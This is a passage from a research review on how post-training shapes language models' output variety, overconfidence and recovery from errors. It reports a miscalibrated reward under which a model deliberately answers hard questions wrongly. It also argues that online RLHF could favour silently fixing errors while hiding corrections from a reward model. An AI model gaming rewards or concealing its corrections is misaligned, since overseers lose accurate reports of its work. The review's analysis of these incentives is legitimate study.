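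A narrow output distribution can also prevent errors. When Yang and colleagues made sampling more random on science and mathematics questions, the Llama 3 70B base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The chat model had fewer unlikely tokens to sample that could lead to a wrong answer, so it probably had fewer errors to recover from.

### Narrowing within a single answer

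Outputs also narrow as they get longer. Yang and colleagues found this in both base and chat models, and even when the prompt was random tokens. To separate this tendency from the effect of post-training, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones and let the model continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. Post-training determined how low the branching factor was and how quickly it fell back.

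Unexpected news had a similar effect. In one test, the prompt described a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package along a planned route. The next message reported either that the robot was progressing normally or that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. The bad news made the models' continuations more varied, though the increase was smaller in heavily post-trained models and sometimes close to zero.

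This may partly explain why models correct injected errors more readily than their own, since an unexpected error could bring back alternatives in the same way. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of error, so this is a guess. They also did not check whether the more varied continuations contained better plans, and a model that reliably switched to the right new plan would show no increase in variety.

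They argue that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers and let a small chat model supply a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. Part of the drop may come from the method itself, since the chat model supplied words exactly where the base model had the most options. Still, a few words in the style of a chat model can narrow a base model's outputs without any training, which suggests that at least some of the narrowing is reversible.

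Another of their experiments is poor evidence that models become locked into a line of reasoning. They cut off a distilled reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations, and accuracy dropped substantially. But a new continuation comes from the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy should not change if the cut answers were an ordinary sample and the settings stayed the same. Something else must have differed between the two runs.

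### Fewer branches and better recovery

Comparing base models with reasoning models casts doubt on the hypothesis. Base models have the widest range of outputs, yet the one Zhu and colleagues tested hardly ever reconsidered a step, while its distilled counterpart did so routinely. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, distilled Llama reasoning models branched even less than ordinary chat models of the same size, including at the same position in the answer. A model with a narrow range of outputs can evidently still learn to reconsider its steps routinely.

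Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *BODHI*, measuring variety and recovery in the same models before and after RLVR. Part of the study used mazes, where a model moves left, right, up or down and every wrong move is easy to identify. They trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, with SFT on 30,000 solutions written by a program and then with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. To test backtracking, they placed each model at about 2,500 dead ends, where the only useful move is to reverse the last one.

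| Model | Entropy of places visited | Average probability of turning back | Dead ends with zero probability of turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 2.34 | 0.007 | 2,422 |
| Qwen3-8B after RLVR | 1.81 | 0.154 | 1,824 |
| SmolLM3-3B after SFT | 1.93 | 0.065 | 476 |
| SmolLM3-3B after RLVR | 1.61 | 0.169 | 357 |

After RLVR, both models explored fewer parts of the mazes but were more likely to turn back at a dead end. Backtracking was still poor, with an average probability of only about one in six. The probability may have been very low before RLVR because the SFT data came from a program, whose solutions presumably contain no wrong turns to reverse. Saha and colleagues do not report how often the base models turned back, so RLVR may have restored an ability that SFT had suppressed.

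The narrowing did have a cost. The researchers also restricted the moves available to Qwen3-8B and counted how many of 500 mazes it solved.

| Restriction | Solved after SFT | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

With illegal moves blocked, the more varied SFT model did much better. RLVR had taught the model to avoid walls, but it had also made valid alternative routes less likely. The condition in the last row resembles a test of recovery because it forces the model off its preferred route. There, the RLVR model lost about 65% of its successes and the SFT model lost 50%. The RLVR model still solved slightly more mazes, but the difference was within the margin of error.

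### Distinct steps in mathematical reasoning

Variety is harder to measure in mathematics, where two steps can be worded differently but mean the same thing. Saha and colleagues collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 contest problems from several strong reasoning models. They split the solutions into steps and used a judge model to merge equivalent steps, which produced a tree for each problem. Each tree branches where correct solutions take different approaches.

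At 200 such points, they sampled 128 continuations from each model and counted the distinct ideas. After RLVR, the distilled Qwen3-8B produced 2.3 fewer on average and the distilled Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer, so the loss of variety went beyond writing style.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to fixed pairs of continuations. RLVR models split the probability less evenly in at least 95% of cases, but the entropy of the choice fell by only 0.006 to 0.035, where an even choice has an entropy of 0.69. The measure averages probability over each continuation's tokens, which makes most choices look nearly even, so the sampled counts better indicate the size of the effect.

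For the recovery test, Saha and colleagues took the beginning of a correct solution, added a step from a different problem and let the model continue. In one example, the solution of an unrelated quadratic equation interrupted a long sum. The final column of the table gives the share of all problems that a model solved both with and without the distracting step.

| Model | Correct after distraction, distilled | Correct after distraction, RLVR | Gain in problems solved both ways |
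|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 17.7% | 5.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.5% | 16.2% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.2% | 25.1% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 86.1% | 29.1 points |

Only the first two rows compare a distilled model before and after RLVR. The other two compare distillation and RLVR applied separately to the same base model, so the 29-point gain is not the effect of adding RLVR to a distilled model.

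Greater general skill does not explain Gemma's improvement, because its accuracy without the distraction rose only from 23.6% to 26.4%. Of the problems it could solve without the distraction, the share it still solved with the distraction rose from about 38% before RLVR to 50% afterwards. Li and Goyal (2025) also found in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* that models recovered better from distracting passages when reinforcement learning followed distillation.

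These results refute the general claim that narrowing prevents recovery, since the same training reduced variety and improved recovery. They do not show that narrowing helps, because RLVR rewards successful repairs, which could improve recovery despite the lost variety. A model that kept its variety might recover even more often. The distractions were also easier to recover from than many real errors, because the model can ignore a step from another problem without finding a mistake in its own reasoning.

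Saha and colleagues tested no preference-tuned model, so it remains open whether a narrower range of outputs hinders recovery after preference fine-tuning. RLVR can make a model more likely to reconsider, whereas preference labels that favour smooth answers could make it less likely to. The two kinds of training might therefore lower the branching factor by the same amount but have opposite effects on recovery. Greater confidence after preference fine-tuning could also make a model less likely to revise, whatever its branching factor.

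### Rare continuations and lost abilities

If training has made reconsidering rare, sampling more randomly restores it only a little. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 into about 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. The rarest continuation becomes three times as likely but remains the rarest. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* that neither changing the temperature nor repeating attempts can alter this order. Repeated attempts can still produce a rare continuation. One with a 2% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts.

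Mixing in the base model's probabilities can change the order. Islah and colleagues combined the trained model's probabilities $p_S$ with the base model's $p_A$:

$$p(y) \propto p_S(y)^{0.7}\; p_A(y)^{0.3}$$

If the trained model gives carrying on a 60% probability and reconsidering 40%, the mixture makes reconsidering the likelier option only if the base model gives reconsidering more than about 72%. If the trained model gives carrying on 90%, the base model must give reconsidering more than 99%. Base models seldom give it such a high probability, which limits how much reconsidering the mixture can restore.

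The researchers tried this mixing, along with local increases in temperature, on problems that small Qwen3 models had failed after SFT or reinforcement learning. A rule that chose among these methods for each problem solved 37.3% of them, against 37.2% for trying again. On a subset where trying again usually failed, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. But the researchers had chosen that subset partly by whether one of the methods worked better than trying again, so some of the gain was guaranteed. The results suggest that the base model's influence may help with particular failures, but they don't show that narrowing was the main reason these models failed. The study did not include models with heavy preference fine-tuning.

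A study of cultural values comes closer to testing how preference fine-tuning affects a disfavoured kind of answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual freedom over loyalty to a group. They then measured which side a model took by default and whether it could take the other when told to. A model could in principle change its default and still be fully able to argue the other side.

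SFT, RLHF and DPO all made the models favour the trained side almost everywhere. With more training, or a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In most failures, they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, and refusal explained little of the decline. Further training only on recognising the matching answer restored much of the ability to take the other side, while mostly preserving the new default.

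Preference fine-tuning can therefore do more than make a kind of answer rare, but choosing between values is a different task from repairing an error. The study's training was also unusually one-sided, since in most runs every label favoured the same side.

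## Overconfidence after alignment training and its effect on revision

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because its confidence in the wrong answer is too high. If preference fine-tuning raises confidence more than accuracy, models could become less likely to check their work, even when they can still correct errors.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

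$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is a made-up example with 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 80% | 0.16 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16, and all of it is overconfidence.

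A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help find mistakes. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

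A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, the number it gives when asked how confident it is, or how certain its wording sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another.

### Confidence before and after post-training

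The claim that post-training harms calibration became widely known through a plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's did not. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through nine more recent reports, on models from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5, and found no calibration results.

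In the largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their final post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
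|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Calibration error and confident errors rose steeply after post-training, both in these results and in an appendix to the same paper, but the exact figures are not reliable. In these results, post-training lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every model family, whereas in the appendix accuracy rose in all four of these families that it covers.

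Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the conversation markers from the questions they gave three post-trained models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B. The base models had made 63, 92 and 18, respectively. By these counts, changes to the parameters explain about half of the increase in Mistral-7B and less in the other two, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they explain most of it.

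On multiple-choice questions, the chat format seems to matter less. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Post-training alone raised calibration error by 0.131 on average and accuracy by 3.7 points. Adding the chat format raised calibration error by only another 0.027.

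These comparisons combine every stage of post-training, but Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B stage by stage. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | All answers with at least 95% confidence | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama-3.1-8B) | 63 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 258 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
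| After DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 28.5% | 13.5% |

The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, mostly because the model became confident about far more of its answers, including correct ones. But the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong also roughly tripled. SFT doubled that share, DPO raised it from 8.0% to 11.6%, and RLVR increased it again. The increase from DPO is good evidence that preference fine-tuning made this model more overconfident.

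Longer preference fine-tuning can also increase confident errors. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues applied DPO to the finished chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 3,000 preference pairs. The number of confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 after one pass through the data, but reached 2,409 after eight passes, when accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. Qwen3-8B showed no comparable increase in confident errors.

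### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right in 70% of cases and answer B in 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. Let $q$ be the probability that it answers A. In imitation training on correct answers, the model's expected score is

$$0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. The model does best by matching the frequencies in the data, so its probabilities are calibrated. If training instead rewards each correct answer with 1, the expected reward is

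$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model at $q = 0.7$, the formula for the ideal solution multiplies the odds of answering A by $e^4$, or about 55, which gives $q = 0.992$.

Always answering A is the right policy here because it is correct 70% of the time, while choosing A with 70% probability is correct only 58% of the time. The harm comes from reading $q$ as confidence. A model could in principle answer A every time and still give 70% as its confidence when asked.

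DPO sharpens probabilities in a different way. Its loss for one preference pair is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The gradient that widens this margin is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at $m = 0$, 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.018 at $m = 4$. It shrinks but never reaches zero, so further passes through the same pairs keep widening the margin, even if the model has no knowledge to favour either answer. Huang and colleagues propose a bounded version of DPO that stops widening the margin at a ceiling, which is lower when the starting model is less certain. After eight passes, the bounded version produced 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO.

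Imitating example answers produces well-calibrated probabilities only if the examples reflect the information available to the model. A question about an obscure person usually appears once in the training data, with one firm answer. Training on such answers can teach a model to answer confidently about facts it hasn't learned, which may be why supervised fine-tuning increased confident errors in Tülu 3.

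In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. All three runs used the same data from seven tasks, including general knowledge, reading and grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
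| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their summary that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but both methods lowered the calibration error. They attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even when the model remains just as confident. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it was probably already overconfident and had less room to get worse. DPO slightly weakened the separation of right from wrong answers, and on the mathematics problems the measure of separation fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

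The excellent result for SFT came from training data that included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right reply, so the model practised the same judgement the researchers later tested. Ordinary SFT on chat answers doesn't include this practice. The experiment shows that SFT can repair calibration when the examples are chosen for that purpose, and can do so after reinforcement learning without reducing accuracy.

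### Confidence in a model's own answers

The kind of confidence that matters most for recovery is a model's confidence in text it has already written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave their six post-trained models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

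On average, the models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. The difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The gap also occurred on grade-school mathematics and on questions without a list of options.

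Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Moving the answers to the user's message therefore reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

This higher confidence could contribute to the blind spot, but the researchers measured only confidence and did not let the models revise anything. Some of the difference may also come from the wording, because in the version with percentages, the models rated "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

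### When a check is worth its cost

Whether overconfidence matters for revision depends on what a check costs and achieves. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a check repairs, $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils through wrongful revision, and $c$ its cost, with a correct answer worth 1. The expected gain from checking is

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s - c,$$

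which is positive when

$$p < \frac{r-c}{r+s}.$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and checking an answer subtracts 0.1 points, corrects half of wrong answers and leaves right answers unchanged. Checking then raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 0.8. If a model is right 60% of the time but has a confidence of 95%, the expected gain based on its confidence is 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.075, so it skips the check. The actual expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1.

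Under this rule, overconfidence does harm only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. At 75% confidence, the same model would still be overconfident but would check anyway. Skipping a check also does less harm when checking can lead the model to change right answers to wrong ones. If this happens to 10% of right answers, the threshold falls to 0.67 and the model in the example loses only 0.04 by not checking.

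The drawbacks of checking matter even more. If checking carries no penalty and never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, it is worthwhile at any confidence below 100%. A model trained without a length penalty could therefore learn to check everything, and its confidence would then hardly affect how often it recovers from mistakes.

Xie and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on trivia questions. Whenever the model's confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold, a program retrieved documents and the model answered again. The program then kept whichever answer the model was more confident in.

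| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 points |
| Starting model | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 points |
| Starting model | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points |
| After SFT | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| After SFT | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 points |
| After SFT | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 points |

Most of the starting model's confidence scores were close to zero or one, so changing the threshold had little effect. Even at 0.9, the rule skipped retrieval for about 70% of the questions and missed 7 points of possible improvement. After SFT, the scores were spread out, and retrieving documents for 58% of the questions achieved 95% of the possible gain. The starting model's confidence was still informative, since the two models gained almost the same amount (7.9 and 8.3 points) when the program retrieved documents for about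 a fifth of the questions. Sharpened confidence mainly kept the rule from retrieving documents for the less obvious mistakes. The experiment is only an analogy for recovery, because a program decided when to retrieve and the model had outside documents for its second answer.

### Whether confident models revise less

Models seem to base some decisions on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let four chat models decline to answer hard multiple-choice questions. A model's earlier confidence in its chosen answer was a far better predictor of whether it declined than the question's difficulty or topic. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening the pattern associated with high confidence made the model decline less often, and weakening it made the model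 decline more often. However, declining is easier than revising because the model doesn't have to find a better answer.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured both confidence and revision. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. In a separate step, the researchers showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

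The model accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but only 27% of those it accepted. Among the wrong answers, higher stated confidence was associated with acceptance (a separation score of 0.737), while the original token probabilities predicted acceptance no better than chance. Stated confidence was therefore more relevant to revision in this model than the confidence Huang and colleagues measured.

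Confidence did not predict whether a revision would succeed. About 28% to 40% of changed answers became correct, whether or not the model had noticed the error. The best prediction from stated confidence and token probabilities was no better than chance, and the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted success only a little better, with a score of 0.614. Lower confidence would therefore make this model revise more often without making each revision more likely to succeed.

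More attempts at revision could still help. Revision raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. If the model had rejected all its wrong answers and corrected them at the same rate, it would have fixed errors on about 7% to 9% of all questions. This is a rough ceiling because it assumes the model would not reject more of its correct answers. The experiment used finished models and trivia answers without written reasoning, so it does not show how preference fine-tuning changes revision or how a model recovers partway through a long solution.

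Huang and colleagues tested revision on answers that models were confident in, where overconfidence should impair it most. They collected equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers from four post-trained models, then asked each model to review its answers carefully. For each answer, the model could confirm it, correct it or say "I do not know".

| Model | Errors corrected | Errors withdrawn | Correct answers kept |
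|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4% | 3% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 3% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | under 1% | 99% | 2% |

The first three models kept most of their confident errors, as the overconfidence explanation would predict. But many of the questions were about obscure facts, and a model that never learned the answer can't supply it on a second try, even if its confidence in the first answer drops.

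The Tülu model, by contrast, withdrew nearly all of these answers, right or wrong, when asked to review them, even though it had given each one at least 95% probability. The request may have triggered the withdrawals, since it included an instruction to say "I do not know" or provide a correction if there was any uncertainty. Without the same test on the SFT checkpoint, there is no way to tell whether DPO caused this behaviour.

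Reinforcement learning provides a stronger counterexample. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence on contest mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers. RLVR also produced the most confident errors of any stage in Tülu 3. Yet R1, whose training relied on RLVR, recovered from errors far more often than ordinary chat models. A model can evidently be overconfident about its final answers and still check the steps behind them. Overconfidence after preference fine-tuning may reduce revision in some models, but we cannot conclude from overconfidence alone that a model recovers badly.

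### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If overconfidence does prevent revision, training a model to be calibrated should help it recover. A common method asks the model to state its confidence $c$ after its answer and adds a penalty for miscalibration to the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the version known as RLCR, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

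$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Doubling the penalty can spoil this, because the best expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so on hard questions the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions that require combining several texts. Its accuracy on the medium-difficulty questions was 42.5% with a reward for correctness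 alone, 41.8% with the single penalty and 23.2% with the double penalty.

With sound versions of the reward, the models became much better calibrated, and their accuracy mostly stayed close to that of models trained for correctness alone, which were the most overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports that earlier calibration methods reduced accuracy.

The main results of Tan and colleagues cover accuracy and stated confidence, but not how often the models revised an answer. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that calibration did not lead to many more successful corrections. This is to be expected, because the model states its confidence only after finishing the answer and cannot use it to make a correction unless it gets another turn.

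*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports this reading. It used the same reward, written as $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. After training, the model became uncertain about many of the wrong answers it had previously given confidently. Most of the internal change was in the final layers, which suggests training altered how the model expressed a signal it already had.

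Stated confidence may also be too coarse to guide revision. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even models trained for calibration used only a few values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that always says 95% is never trained toward 60%, even when 60% would get a higher reward. Newer models have similar problems without calibration training. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of guessing an author's age, three of six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. A rule that checked these models' least confident answers would tend to check correct answers and miss the errors.

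The bounded version of DPO would allow a cleaner test, because it changes confidence during preference fine-tuning itself. Researchers could train two copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs, one with standard DPO and one with the bounded version, then give both models the same faulty solutions. If the bounded model were less confident and recovered more often, without revising correct work more often, overconfidence would be a likely cause of the difference.

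## How reinforcement learning on checked answers builds self-verification

The models that recover best from errors, though overconfident, were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or learned from a model that was. They probably recover well because the RLVR reward depends only on the final result, so correcting a mistake can increase it.

### Why a reward for the result favours backtracking

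Suppose a model backtracks in a fifth of its attempts at a problem, and solves the problem in 70% of those attempts and 40% of its direct attempts. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. GRPO and similar algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, and make attempts that score above it more likely. On average, attempts with backtracking score 0.24 above 0.46 and direct attempts score 0.06 below it, so training shifts the model toward backtracking.

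How fast this happens depends on how often the model already backtracks. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the share of attempts with backtracking, $b = \sigma(\theta)$, then the average reward is $0.4 + 0.3\,b$ and training follows its slope:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,(0.4 + 0.3\,b) = 0.3\,b\,(1-b)$$

The slope is 0.048 at $b$ = 20% and about 27 times smaller at 0.6%, the rate at which Zhu and colleagues saw a base model reconsider a step. With eight attempts per problem, 83% of problems would include at least one attempt with backtracking at the higher rate, but only 5% would at the lower rate, leaving training little backtracking to reinforce.

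Preference labels can discourage backtracking even when it produces more correct answers. In the earlier ten-question example, backtracking lost eight of the ten comparisons, but a checker that gives one point per correct answer would give it 10 points and direct answers 8.

Models tend to backtrack when something has gone wrong, so attempts with backtracking may succeed less often than the rest. Suppose half of all attempts contain an error, the model backtracks in 40% of those, and half of these repairs succeed. Every attempt with an error and no backtracking fails, and every attempt without an error succeeds. Attempts with backtracking then succeed 50% of the time and the others 62.5%, so backtracking looks harmful. But once an error has occurred, backtracking raises the chance of success from zero to one half. Training still makes backtracking after an error more likely, provided the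 model's internal activity differs enough between wrong and right steps.

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found a similar reversal for length. Among a small Qwen3 model's attempts at the same problem, longer ones were slightly less likely to be correct on average, yet RLVR made the model's answers more than four times as long. Their explanation is that a behaviour's overall correlation with reward does not determine whether training amplifies it. For a behaviour $z$, such as length, and a reward $R$, they derive

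$$\text{Cov}(z,R) = \sum_k z_k r_k + \text{remainder}, \qquad \text{initial change in } z = \sum_k \mu_k\, z_k r_k$$

Each $k$ is a direction in which training can change the parameters. $z_k$ and $r_k$ measure how the behaviour and the reward vary along that direction, and $\mu_k$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to it. Suppose $z_k r_k$ is +1 in a direction with sensitivity 10 and −3 in a direction with sensitivity 1. The correlation is then negative (1 − 3 = −2, ignoring the remainder), but the behaviour increases (10 − 3 = +7). So we can't predict whether RLVR will produce more backtracking texts just by counting how often they succeed.

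### Practice on a model's own mistakes

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites work on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues (2011) for the idea that a learner has to experience its own mistakes to learn how to recover from them. For example, a driving program trained only on recordings of a good driver who never leaves the lane has no example to follow once it drifts toward the edge. Similarly, SFT on flawless answers doesn't show a model how to recover from an error. In RLVR, the model continues from its own mistakes and receives a reward when it reaches a correct answer.

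*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also objects that the argument does not obviously apply to text, because a language model cannot delete what it has written. A driver who steers back into the lane ends up where they would have been anyway, but a model's wrong step stays in its input even after the model corrects it.

The objection is right that the wrong step stays in the text, but a model can still recover from it. The large chat models that Silver and colleagues tested often did so without deleting anything. Deletion may matter less than recognising a bad state. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained small Llama models to write a special token when they should return from a partial solution to an earlier state. This improved accuracy considerably on an arithmetic puzzle, even when the researchers used the token only to judge partial solutions and did not let the models go back.

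If practice on its own outputs were enough to teach a model to recover from mistakes, online RLHF should teach this too, since the model writes the answers that the reward model scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares standard DPO with an online version, using small Pythia models that summarise forum posts. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst as a pair. Both versions used the same human preference data, SFT checkpoint and loss. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

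| Model | Wins after SFT | Wins after standard DPO | Wins after online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.2% | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 30.5% | 54.9% | 60.8% |

Online training did better, but the experiment did not measure recovery from mistakes, and a short summary leaves little room for it. The paper favors the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model narrows the search for a model that writes good summaries.

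Whether online RLHF teaches recovery should depend on the reward model. Suppose the reward model detects a share $d$ of errors, gives 1 to an answer that seems correct and 0 to one in which it detects an error, and subtracts $v$ for a visible correction. A wrong answer then scores $1-d$ on average and an openly corrected one scores $1-v$, so open correction raises the reward only if $d$ is greater than $v$. If the reward model detects 20% of errors and subtracts 0.3 for a visible correction, leaving an error scores 0.8 on average and openly correcting it scores 0.7. Correcting the error without showing the correction scores 1, so it raises the average reward whenever the reward model detects any errors. Online RLHF could therefore encourage silent recovery while discouraging open correction, though no published study appears to have tested this.

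### R1 and the importance of the starting model

The best-known early evidence for RLVR comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model in the strict sense, with no SFT beforehand. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and followed the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, began to check its own work, reflect on earlier steps and explore alternatives. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

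R1-Zero had no example answers to imitate after pretraining, so SFT cannot explain the change. But the accuracy gain reflects both better recovery and fewer errors. R1-Zero's texts were hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers added SFT when they built R1. They saved preference rewards for the final stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this order to the fragility of reasoning skills early in training. Silver and colleagues found that R1 still recovers from most injected errors. Preference training late in the process therefore need not destroy recovery.

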